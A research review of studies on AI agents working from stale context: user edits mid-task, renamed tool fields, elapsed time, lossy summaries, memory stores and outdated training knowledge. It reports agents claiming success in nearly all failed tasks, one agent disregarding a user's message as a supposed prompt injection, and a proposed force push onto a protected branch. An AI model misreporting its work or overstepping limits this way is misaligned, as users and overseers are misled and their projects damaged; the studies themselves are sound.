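*SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied one common source of change, users editing code while the agent works on it. The study used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that show whether a fix works. For most tasks, a separate agent wrote a small edit, seven lines on average, that looked sensible but conflicted with the correct fix. When the agent under test reached the relevant code, the software applied this edit and sent a message from a simulated user who was sure the edit was right. It did this up to three times per task, and the user became more insistent each time.

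In SWE-Touch, the average success rate of nine models fell by 7.7 points when the user intervened. GPT-5.5 fell only from 80.5% to 79.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 85.2% to 83.3%, but Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when it worked alone and eighth when the user intervened. These losses are much smaller than those in SWE-Shift, but the two benchmarks differ in their models, tasks and kinds of change, and SWE-Touch scores only whether the finished code passes its tests.

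Tan and colleagues varied the intervention to find out which part caused the harm. Messages without an edit changed the scores of four models by between −2 and +3 points. Edits without a message, which come closest to the free-shipping example, lowered all four scores, by 1 point for GPT-5.5 and 9.5 for MiniMax M2.7. Adding the message to the edit did not reliably help. In another comparison, the user made a small edit that was a step toward the fix, and the average score across seven models changed by only 0.1 points. Agents can thus cope with interruptions and with other people's code, but they have trouble when that code is wrong.

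Tan and colleagues examined 526 failed runs with conflicting edits, all on tasks that the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of them, the user's faulty code was still active at the end. Some of these agents may have been following instructions, because the simulated user had told them to keep the edit. But MiniMax M2.7 also did worse after silent edits, so following instructions cannot fully explain the failures, at least for that model.

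Claude Opus 4.8 kept the faulty code in only 17% of its failures, and more often replaced it with something that was also wrong. Models that removed or revised the edit more often tended to lose less, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across the nine models. But in a smaller sample of 90 runs, 28% of those in which the agent acted against the user's last edit still failed.

In one Django task, Opus mistook the user's message about an edit for a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to take control of a model. It ignored the message and wrote the correct fix itself. But the file had changed, and Opus didn't check this properly or remove the user's code. The finished file contained the correct fix followed by three copies of that code, which undid the fix.

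Strong models' scores fell more on longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, whose reference solutions change 730 lines on average, Opus's score fell by 10 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 8. Neither model's score fell on 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. These results are much less certain than the main ones, because each task was run only twice and a 10-point drop is a difference of five runs in 50.

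It is harder to establish how often users do this. Tan and colleagues found changes by the user in 59% of the sessions in a public collection of real coding sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the collection, divides its sessions by who wrote the code that the developer finally saved to the project. The user wrote all of it in 25.0% of sessions, the user and the agent both contributed in 33.9%, and the agent wrote practically all of it in 41.1%. The first two figures add up to 58.9%, nearly the same as Tan and colleagues' figure.

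That figure therefore seems to measure who wrote the code, so it doesn't show that the user made changes while the agent was working. A developer who asks an agent to explain a file and then writes all the code alone would count toward it. The share of sessions in which a user changes something the agent has already read may be much lower. The developers in SWE-chat also chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. Their habits are changing quickly too, with the share of sessions in which the agent writes practically all the code rising from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

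### When a tool's interface changes

Agents also learn from the transcript how to use their tools, and this knowledge can go out of date in the same way. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly than SWE-Shift did. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail program, each in two versions that differ in one detail. An agent first completes a task with one version, then gets a similar task with either the same version or the other one. It is scored only on whether the program ends up storing what the user asked for.

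In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a meeting and entered the participants in a field named "attendees". The calendar then renamed the field "guests". The tool description that came with the next request listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees" again. The calendar accepted the call, ignored the unknown field and stored a meeting without participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the meeting.

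When the program's documentation was complete, agents with no earlier task succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of change. Agents whose earlier task used the same version always succeeded, but those whose earlier task used the other version succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. The transcripts of these two groups were similar in length, so length cannot explain the difference. In 347 of the 348 failures, the agent reported that it had done the task.

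Agents with experience from an earlier task had largely stopped checking the documentation. When the meaning of a number had changed, 70% of agents without an earlier task searched the documentation before they acted. Among agents with an earlier task, at most 6% did, whether or not their experience was still valid. In one run, the reasoning from GLM-5.3-Flash included "I already know the format from the previous search". Relying on experience is sensible as long as tools stay the same. When the documentation left out what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, valid experience raised success from 63% to 100%, while outdated experience lowered it to 23%.

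The changes in this test are especially hard to notice because they give no error message. Real services can behave this way too. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which four of five services ignored an unknown field without returning an error. They also found that the to-do application Todoist and two add-on tools for it differ on whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest.

Telling agents that the tool had been updated barely helped. They did much better when they read back the stored result after each action, because they could easily spot a meeting saved without participants. Checking this way took more than twice as many calls to the model. The six models in the study did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model, so the size of the effect in the strongest systems is unknown.

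### Changes outside software

Agents that plan trips or operate a screen have the same problem. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a simulation of six cities, where traffic, weather and opening hours can change while the agent works. In one task, the agent has to arrange a dinner for several people. During the task, a suitable restaurant becomes unavailable and another extends its hours. The agent can find this out with its search tools, but only if it checks again.

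Zhou and colleagues compared tasks in a changing world with versions in which nothing changed. Agents' success rates were 70.3% lower in one kind of changing world and 79.3% lower in another. These drops are relative, so an agent that solved 30% of the unchanging tasks would solve about 9% after a 70.3% drop. Zhou and colleagues identify a failure to monitor changes as a major cause. The tasks were already hard, and even the strongest agent solved only 38% of the basic tasks of finding and identifying places in an unchanging city.

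Looking again before every action is not always enough, because a source can change between the look and the action. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested agents that work from images of a screen. In one task, the agent had to click on a balloon that moved at eight pixels a second. Qwen3.8-27B always succeeded when the screen paused while the model was thinking. When the balloon kept moving, the model always failed because it clicked where the balloon used to be, even though its reply arrived before the deadline. In another task, a trading signal reversed after two seconds, so the agent acted on a signal that no longer applied. Rereading cannot prevent this kind of error unless the agent also acts faster or the software checks that the action is still valid when it arrives.

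### Repairing the context

An agent cannot tell from its context that a file has changed, so Liu and colleagues propose that software should track the changes. Their system, Concord, sits between the harness and the sources the agent reads. It borrows from processor design, where several parts of a computer hold copies of the same data and the hardware has to update or discard those copies when the original changes.

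When the contents of a file enter the context, Concord first records which file and lines they came from, where they are in the context, and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. In practice, the hash changes if and only if the contents do.

When someone edits a file, Concord compares the hashes and looks up every observation that came from that file. It marks an observation as stale only if the edit overlaps with the lines in that observation. If the agent read lines 1 to 20 and the edit affects only line 200, the observation is still correct.

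Concord then repairs the stale observations before the model's next call. If the change is small, it replaces the old text with the new text in place. A change can count as small, for instance, if the passage has the same number of tokens as before and at most about a fifth of them differ. If the change is larger, Concord removes the old text from the model's view and adds a notice that the agent must read the file again. In the free-shipping example, it would replace 100 with 50 in the agent's copy of the file, so the model would no longer see the old number.

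Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one document. They saved the documents as files and changed a detail, such as a date or a name, in a sentence that the answer depended on. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence, they restored the original. An agent that relied on its first reading would probably give a wrong answer, but could have found the right one by reading the file again.

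They compared Concord with three alternatives. In the simplest, the agent got no sign that the file had changed. In the second, the next tool result included an alert that the file had been modified. The third gave the agent a diff tool, which shows the old and new text side by side, and blocked its answer until it had looked at the latest differences. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model answered correctly.

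| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Alert | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Diff tool | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Files never changed | 40 | 40 | 40 |

With Concord, all three models did as well as if the files had never changed. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the diff tool. Claude Sonnet 5 used about 503,000 tokens with Concord, 590,000 with no help and 1.08 million with the diff tool. These counts leave out any extra computation needed to process the prompt again after an edit near its start.

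The alert was less effective because it included only the fact that a file had changed, not the new text. The old sentence remained in the context, and the agent still had to decide to open the file. Liu and colleagues traced all 40 of GLM 5.2's cases. When it reread a file after the alert, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases. When it did not, it was correct in only 2 of the 8 cases where it had seen the alert during its work, and in 4 of the 14 where the alert came only as it tried to answer. The agent chose when to reread, so the cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. The result also fits Xu and colleagues' finding that their agents rarely changed their behaviour after an announcement.

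Claude Code's note about changed files is also a kind of alert. Liu and colleagues did not test it, and it may work better than theirs. But their results suggest that such a note is more useful if it includes the new text or makes the agent read the file before continuing.

The test is small and favours Concord in several ways. The agents could search, list and read files and give an answer, but they had no shell, the text interface coding agents normally use to run commands. In ordinary work, an agent could run the shop's program with an order of 60 and see that shipping was free, so agents without any help might make fewer such mistakes than they did in the test.

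A shell would also make Concord's task harder. The version that Liu and colleagues tested detects only changes made through one editing tool, and every change in their test went through that tool. Unless extended, it would miss changes made by a shell command, another program or a user's text editor. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a harness that instead scans the agent's whole workspace after each group of edits and compares the hashes of all files. If a file has changed, the harness marks the information it extracted from that file as stale until it refreshes that information. The scan detects file changes made in more ways, but it cannot detect a change in an outside database.

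The questions were also unusual because the final version of each file matched the real world. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, so a model may have known some of the answers from training. That could partly explain why agents with no help still got 15 to 24 questions right. A model could not answer a question about a particular shop's shipping threshold from memory.

Concord also corrects only the observations, but an agent often draws conclusions from a file and writes them into a plan or summary. If the agent has noted that orders under 100 are charged for shipping and that threshold later changes, Concord will update the number in the agent's copy of the file but leave the note as it is.

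## Elapsed time and memories carried between sessions

Information in a transcript can also go out of date while nobody is working. A user might ask an assistant about the wait at a restaurant, learn that it is ten minutes, and come back three hours later to ask whether to set off. The pause adds no text, so the transcript shows the order of the messages but not the time between them.

Software could write the time into the prompt, but one obstacle is cost. *When the Clock Is a Tool* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that if a time near the top of the prompt changes with every call, the provider can't reuse its earlier computation. Stamping each message once, when it arrives, avoids the problem because the old stamps never change.

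Coding agents often infer the time from file dates, log entries and test durations in their tool results. *your agents are not time aware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of how well Claude Code and Codex could estimate the time they had just spent on a task. They were almost always right when they had a clock tool, and only a few percentage points off with their ordinary tools. The estimates were much worse when the models had only the transcript, and the errors doubled when the researchers also removed every mention of time. Transcript length correlated strongly with working time (0.91), but it cannot show how long a user was away.

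### Deciding whether to look again

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models take such pauses into account. Their dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In a typical conversation, the model looks something up with a tool, and the user later asks a question that the earlier result could answer. The model can either answer from that result or call the tool again.

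Each conversation comes in three versions that differ only in the pause before the last question. The pause lengths depend on how quickly the information tends to change.

| Speed of change | Example | Short pause | Medium pause | Long pause |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderate | Hotel availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast | Stock market orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

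The actual pauses vary around these averages. At least five people rated each version on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions on which the raters clearly agreed. The raters preferred a direct answer in 1,904 of them and a new tool call in 1,112.

The score gives equal weight to both kinds of case. If $c$ is the share of cases needing a call in which the model makes one, and $d$ is the share of the other cases in which it answers directly, the normalized alignment rate is

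$$\text{NAR} = \frac{c + d}{2}.$$

A model that always calls the tool has $c = 1$ and $d = 0$, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. Some small models, such as Ministral-8B, called the tool almost every time, so they repeated many calls needlessly. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models usually answered directly, so they skipped many calls that people wanted. Timestamps on every message helped some of the larger models, but none scored above 65%. With timestamps, most models called the tool more often both when people wanted a new call and when they didn't, whereas a model that accounted for the pauses would have called it more often in the first case and less often in the second.

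When Cheng and colleagues also stated how much time had passed, scores rose by at most four points, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Models called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the pauses were of similar length, so they may treat the number of messages as a sign of how much time has passed. Six Qwen3 models rarely mentioned time in their written reasoning. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts included a timestamp, and at most 16% used a word such as "time" or "hour".

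The human target is a reasonable standard, but it is based on what people would prefer and doesn't measure whether the information had changed. The raters also saw all three pauses side by side, which drew their attention to the time, while a model saw only one version. The models tested, which included OpenAI's o3, are now well behind the best available.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules clearly helped o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. Cheng and colleagues then trained five open models with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Let $r_w$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the original to give the preferred response, and let $r_l$ be the same quantity for the rejected one. Training minimizes

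$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_w - r_l) - \delta\big), \qquad \delta = |S - 1.5|.$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $S$ is the average human rating. The margin $\delta$ is largest when the raters all strongly agreed, so clear cases affect training the most. After training on 50 scenarios, all five models improved greatly on the other 26. This training changes how a model decides, whereas a reminder only adds a line of text that may have no effect. The five models had at most eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

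### What summaries leave out

*TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding sessions, found that the harness compacted the transcript into a summary at least once in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude sessions. The compacted sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each, so an agent may work from a summary of a summary. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

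Suppose a user tells an agent on Wednesday that it may wipe the test database until a customer trial starts on Friday. The summary that replaces this message might keep the permission but omit the end date. The summary is still correct on Thursday, but on Friday the agent has no way to tell that the permission has expired.

The instructions for writing summaries do little to prevent this. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions that Codex uses. They require a concise summary of progress, decisions, constraints, user preferences, next steps and important data, but not a record of when each fact was true or what it depended on.

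*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured how often compaction drops users' constraints in 44 real sessions from the SWE-chat collection. A language model listed 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction, and a judge model checked whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries dropped 19% of them overall. They dropped 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. An agent may still follow a dropped instruction, since some harnesses reload standing instructions from a file. If it doesn't, it can finish a feature but change a file that the user had told it not to touch.

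Rereading the sources could repair some of the damage. According to *CliffCompaction* (2026), the model may not do this because it treats a summary as complete when most of it is right. The CliffCompaction method keeps the user's instructions and the model's own messages word for word through two compactions and then discards them. This avoids distortion but loses older material completely. Claude Code users can also specify what a summary should focus on, according to Anthropic's *context window*, but they then have to foresee what the agent will need.

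### Notes in place of the transcript

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, measured what an agent loses when it has only its own notes. The test uses 78 questions from LongMemEval, a collection of long conversations with an assistant. Each question concerns a fact that changed during the conversations. In one condition, the model reads all the relevant conversations and then answers. In the other, it reads them one at a time, rewrites its notes after each, and can't reread earlier conversations. The notes are limited to 300 characters, about 50 words.

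GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly with the full text and 77% from its notes. It answered thirteen questions correctly only with the full text, and one only with the notes. The older GPT-4.1-mini fell from 82% to 63%. In one case, when asked where a woman named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, although she had moved to the suburbs.

That error comes from a lost fact, not an outdated one. Patel attributes most errors to notes that had dropped the relevant fact or had never been updated, but does not report how many there were of each. The experiment also had no comparison questions about facts that stayed the same. It therefore shows that very short notes lead to errors, but changes in the facts may account for only some of them.

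A larger notebook did not help in a second test, which used GPT-4.1-mini and 25 of the questions. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when Patel increased the number of conversations from about two to 48, most of them irrelevant. Raising the notebook's limit to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%. Every answer changed with the larger notebook, but four went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate benefit.

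Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to keep better notes. The training data were invented conversations in which, for example, a user settles in Chicago and later moves to Atlanta. The model attempted each conversation eight times, and training favoured the attempts that ended with the current city. By step 175 nearly every attempt succeeded, so there was nothing left to learn from comparing them, and the run stopped. On the real questions, accuracy rose from 9.0% (7 correct answers) to 16.7% (13), so the trained model still failed on five questions out of six. Patel ran the training only once, so the gain is encouraging but weak evidence.

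Commercial assistants also have trouble keeping memories current. Patel cites OpenAI's own test of how well ChatGPT's memory updates outdated information. The success rate was 75.1%, up from 9.4% in 2024.

### Memory stores

A memory store keeps many short records outside the context, such as "the user lives in Seattle". At the start of a session, or when the user asks something, software searches the store and copies the most relevant records into the prompt. A common method converts the question and each record into vectors and picks the records whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the question's. A record of the user's old city can match a question about where they live just as well as a record of the new one, because similarity of meaning does not depend on age. If both records end up in the prompt, the model has to choose between the old city and the current one.

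When a user states a change outright, replacing the old value with the new one works well. *TEPA* (2026) reports that a memory store using this rule led to correct answers on 89% of questions about updated facts, compared with 58% for a store that kept everything. Labelling old records is less reliable if the search ignores the labels. *StaleBench* (2026) tested Graphiti, an open-source memory system that marks contradicted records as invalid. After six statements, Graphiti had applied the labels, but its default search still returned invalid records alongside valid ones and did not list the current record first.

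To replace an old memory, software must recognise that a new statement concerns the same fact, and people often don't make this obvious. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one invalid without contradicting it. In half of them, both remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the rest, a change to one fact affects another.

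One of their examples is a user who tells the assistant how much they love cycling ten miles to the office every day. Later, the user complains that a doctor wants them to keep a leg cast on for at least six more weeks. The user never mentions the commute again. In the test, conversations containing two such remarks sit among 48 unrelated ones, about 150,000 tokens in total. The model then has to answer three separate questions:

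- The direct question is whether the user still cycles to work.
- The false-premise question takes the old fact for granted, and asks for a new scenic cycling route for tomorrow's commute.
- The everyday request comes from the user, who has a meeting at the office tomorrow and wants to know the best way to get there.

To pass, the model has to recognise that cycling is no longer possible, question the premise, and suggest something like a taxi. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for several models and for two memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini, the existing LightMem and CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues.

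| System | Direct question | False premise | Everyday request | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 37.0 | 0.8 | 15.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any model without a memory system. It often recognised a change when asked directly, but then went along with a question that ignored the same change. Knock-on effects were harder. Gemini scored 69% on direct questions about them, compared with 92% when both remarks concerned the same fact.

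Some of these failures are open to dispute. In one scenario, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The model is meant to conclude that the user has moved away, but the user could also be on holiday. The false-premise questions refer to "the user" in the third person, so a model could take them as instructions from someone who knows the current situation. The scoring seems sound. A judge model agreed with human graders on 95.8% of 240 answers, and it mostly erred by rejecting answers that the graders accepted.

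On the direct and false-premise questions, the memory system LightMem found the new information about 78% of the time, but it usually ranked an old record first. When new information arrived, LightMem's search for related records often found the old one, yet the system marked only 3.3% of these old records as needing an update. In one case, LightMem correctly answered that a user who had moved to Austin no longer lived in Seattle, but when asked for neighbourhood resources there, it gave advice about Seattle. In that search, the old record ranked first and the best record about Austin ranked tenth.

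### Revising memories as they arrive

CUPMem looks for outdated records when new information comes in, before anyone asks a question. It sorts records into fixed categories, such as health, location, work and transport. The remark about the cast would go under health. A language model then predicts which other categories the change might affect, probably including transport in this case. CUPMem also runs a limited search through the remaining records in case the prediction missed something.

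A language model decides whether to keep each retrieved record, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the current situation as unknown. The last option fits the cyclist, who has not said how they now get to work. When a question arrives, CUPMem checks whether the question assumes that a stale record is still true, then answers using only active records.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The improvement was largest on false premises, where the stored labels show whether the premise still holds. On everyday requests, CUPMem scored 37.5%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system, perhaps because the model still has to work out what the change means for the task. A stronger model may help. *TRACE* (2026) tested CUPMem with a Qwen model on a small set of knock-on scenarios, and it scored 81% overall and 75% on everyday requests.

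CUPMem costs about \$0.37 per scenario, compared with \$0.02 for LightMem. Chao and colleagues chose its categories without using the test scenarios, but a fixed list will not cover every kind of fact about a person. Each scenario contains only one change. Over months of use, a system could wrongly retire records that are still true, and the test does not measure how often that happens.

### Checking a record before acting on it

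An agent could instead check its records when it relies on them. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose memory lists a project's branch as unprotected. The project has since protected the branch, so nobody may overwrite its history. The agent relies on its record and proposes a force push, a command that overwrites a branch's history. StateWise checks the branch's actual status, corrects the record and has the agent plan again. The agent then opens a pull request, which submits the change for review.

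Peng and colleagues looked for such errors in practice in 100 SWE-chat sessions. A language model found 60 possible cases in which an agent kept using old information despite evidence against it, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages.

StateWise first has to find out which records matter for a proposed action. If $P$ is the agent's planner, $T$ the task and $S$ the retrieved records, the proposed action is $a = P(T, S)$. StateWise removes or changes a single record $r$, which gives a modified set $S_r$, and plans again. The record is decision-critical if

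$$P(T, S_r) \neq a.$$

In the example, the proposed command depends on the branch's status, so StateWise checks that record. It uses read-only commands to check facts about the project and asks the developer about intent. If it finds an error, it saves the correction along with the old value and the evidence. It then checks the new plan before the agent carries it out, and stops if a necessary fact is still uncertain.

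Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding cases, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some cases required an action, and in others the right decision was to stop.

| Condition | Correct and safe | Unsafe action |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0.0% |

Deleting the wrong record prevented most of the unsafe actions but did little to restore the success rate, because the agent still lacked the information it needed. With StateWise, an agent that started with a wrong record did better than an unaided agent with a correct one, so some of the benefit must come from the additional checks and planning, not just from correcting the record.

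In a separate comparison, an agent prompted to inspect the project and refresh its information succeeded in 42.0% of cases, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. The agent refreshed something in 105 of the 150 cases, but it chose what to inspect and may have missed the record that mattered. Requiring approval for each action prevented unsafe actions, but the agent succeeded in only 36.0% of cases. Rejecting a force push protects the branch, but the wrong record stays in memory and can lead the agent to propose the same push again.

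Peng and colleagues tested this with 32 sequences of four related tasks. After each task, they cleared the conversation and the project files but kept the memory. Agents with StateWise succeeded in 92.7% of the later tasks, compared with 1.0% for agents that kept the wrong record.

The cases suit this approach because each contains one planted error and a simulated developer answers the questions. StateWise also needs someone to write a description of every tool in advance, listing the facts an action may depend on and the ways to check them. StateWise can't verify a fact if the description provides no way to check it.

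## Recognising that learned facts have gone out of date

The facts in a model's weights can go out of date just like the records in a memory store, but no software can mark which facts in the weights have changed. Suppose a user asks who a country's prime minister is, and a new one took office after the model's training cutoff. To answer correctly, the model has to consider today's date and recognise that the name it learned may no longer be right. It then has to search and accept a result that contradicts its training. A model can do well at one of these steps and still fail at the next.

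### Today's date

A model has no clock, so the date has to come from its context or its training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests to find out which year models treat as current and whether a prompt can change it.

One test uses grammar. The prompt is "In [year] there", and the next word is usually a verb. After "In 1960 there" the likely verb is "was", while after a year far in the future it is "will". Let $p_y(\text{past})$ be the combined probability of "was" and "were" after year $y$, and $p_y(\text{future})$ that of "is", "are" and "will". The tense-based year is the earliest year at which the second exceeds the first:

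$$\min\{\,y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{future})\,\}.$$

In 13 base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, the year at which a model switched tense differed from its training cutoff by about ten months on average. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has training data up to December 2023 and switched tense at 2022.

That year seems to come from the training text. OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from public data in two stages, first a large collection of web text and then a smaller, curated one. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples from both stages, and applied the same rule to the counts.

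| Source of the tense-based year | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of year and verb in one sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The counts and the models both moved to later years in the second stage. Next-token training would be expected to have this effect, because it rewards a model for using the tense people used when writing about each year.

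The other test uses ten different prompts that directly request the current year, such as one for a story that begins with the current year. Before instruction training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After developers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on example instructions and responses, it answered 2023 every time, which was also the most common year in the examples.

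To find out how this answer arose, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on altered versions of the examples. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every four-digit number, it answered 2223. So learning to follow instructions was enough to make the model answer consistently with one year, but the years in the examples influenced which year it gave.

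Developers commonly state the date in the system prompt, the general instructions at the top of the context. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with every year from 1900 to 2250, using a version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned on examples that also stated the year in the system prompt. The model gave the year in the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its use of tense matched the prompt in only 1.7%, or six of the 351 years. Without that fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

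Larger models varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both stated the right year every time, but the tense-based year matched in 1% of cases for the 9B model and 53% for the 27B model. Editing the weights could change either year, but no single edit changed both.

These match rates make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use, where the date in the prompt is usually only a year or two past the training cutoff. OLMo2-1B switched tense at 2029 when the prompt gave the year as 2029, but at 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and they did not measure whether the tense-based year affects an agent's behaviour, such as how often it searches. Their results show that a model can state the correct date while its choice of words still reflects an earlier one.

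A model can also give facts that were already out of date at its training cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics or the latest winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave the answer current at their cutoff only 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. Older hosts and winners have had more time to appear in the training text. After instruction training, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%.

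### Where a model's knowledge ends

If a model can identify its training cutoff, it can compare that with today's date and treat events between the two dates as unknown. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested whether models report their cutoffs correctly in *LLMLagBench*. They wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and chose events that nobody could have predicted reliably. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2. An algorithm then divided the timeline into periods with similar scores to find the dates when a model's average score changed sharply. It penalised each extra division so that it would ignore small fluctuations.

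The table compares the last such drop with the cutoff that the developer gives and the one that the model gives when asked.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Last drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
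| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the models. Of these, 17 gave an earlier date than the developer, and the other six gave the same date. One likely reason is that a model's training text contains a lot about older models and very little about the model itself. For example, GPT-OSS-120B answered September 2021, which is OpenAI's cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier model that people have written about extensively.

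If a model has today's date but places its training cutoff too early, it will at worst search more than it needs to. If it takes its cutoff to be today's date, it may treat real events as if they had not happened yet. In September 2025, Willison asked Nano Banana, a Google image model, for the main events of December 2024. According to his post, which van Adrichem and colleagues cite, the model replied that this date was in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025.

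Models also differ in how often they decline to answer instead of guessing. After its scores dropped, Grok 4 declined 77% of the questions, up from 6.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, declined only 12.6% and guessed at most of the rest. Refusals complicate the measurement, because a model trained to decline questions about recent events may be able to answer some of them.

Many models' scores also dropped well before their cutoffs, and models from nine developers had a drop in the same month, February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these earlier drops reflect separate phases of training, but it seems unlikely that all nine developers changed training phases at the same point. The cause may be something the models have in common, such as harder questions or less text about later events.

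Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested one fact at a time whether models know which facts they know. They wanted to check financial backtests, which measure how well a model would have predicted past events and are misleading if the model already knows what happened. They collected 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation rates, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

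In one version of each question, the model has to choose the correct value. Another version lists every value twice, once stated as known and once as a guess. Qian and colleagues measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out those that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Random guessing would score about 27%.

GPT-5 chose the correct value 76% of the time but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. It was right 95% of the time when it claimed to know a fact and 61% of the time when it said it didn't. These denials may be less inaccurate than they look, because a model could pick one of four numbers for seeming slightly more familiar and reasonably call that a guess. By contrast, the two small Qwen models claimed to know roughly 70% of the facts but chose correctly only 36% to 37% of the time.

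A model can also claim to know facts from periods it learned little about. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know figures up to early 2023. Its developer, Meta, gives a cutoff of December 2023. On the news questions from Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's scores last dropped in September 2023, over two years after its accuracy fell on the financial figures. When a model's knowledge ends therefore depends on the kind of fact, and widely reported events are probably easier to learn than an exact exchange rate.

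When Qian and colleagues also added an instruction to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of facts GPT-5 claimed to know already fell from 39% to 1%. Its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%, so it was still using facts it no longer claimed to know.

Neither study directly measured whether models recognise that a fact may have changed. Some facts, such as the inflation rate first published for June 2023, stay the same, while others, such as who is prime minister, change. Sometimes nothing in a question indicates that the date matters. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model relied on older US standards and did not mention that the EU had made this level its limit in February 2024. Even a model that knows its exact cutoff would need to recognise that safety limits change.

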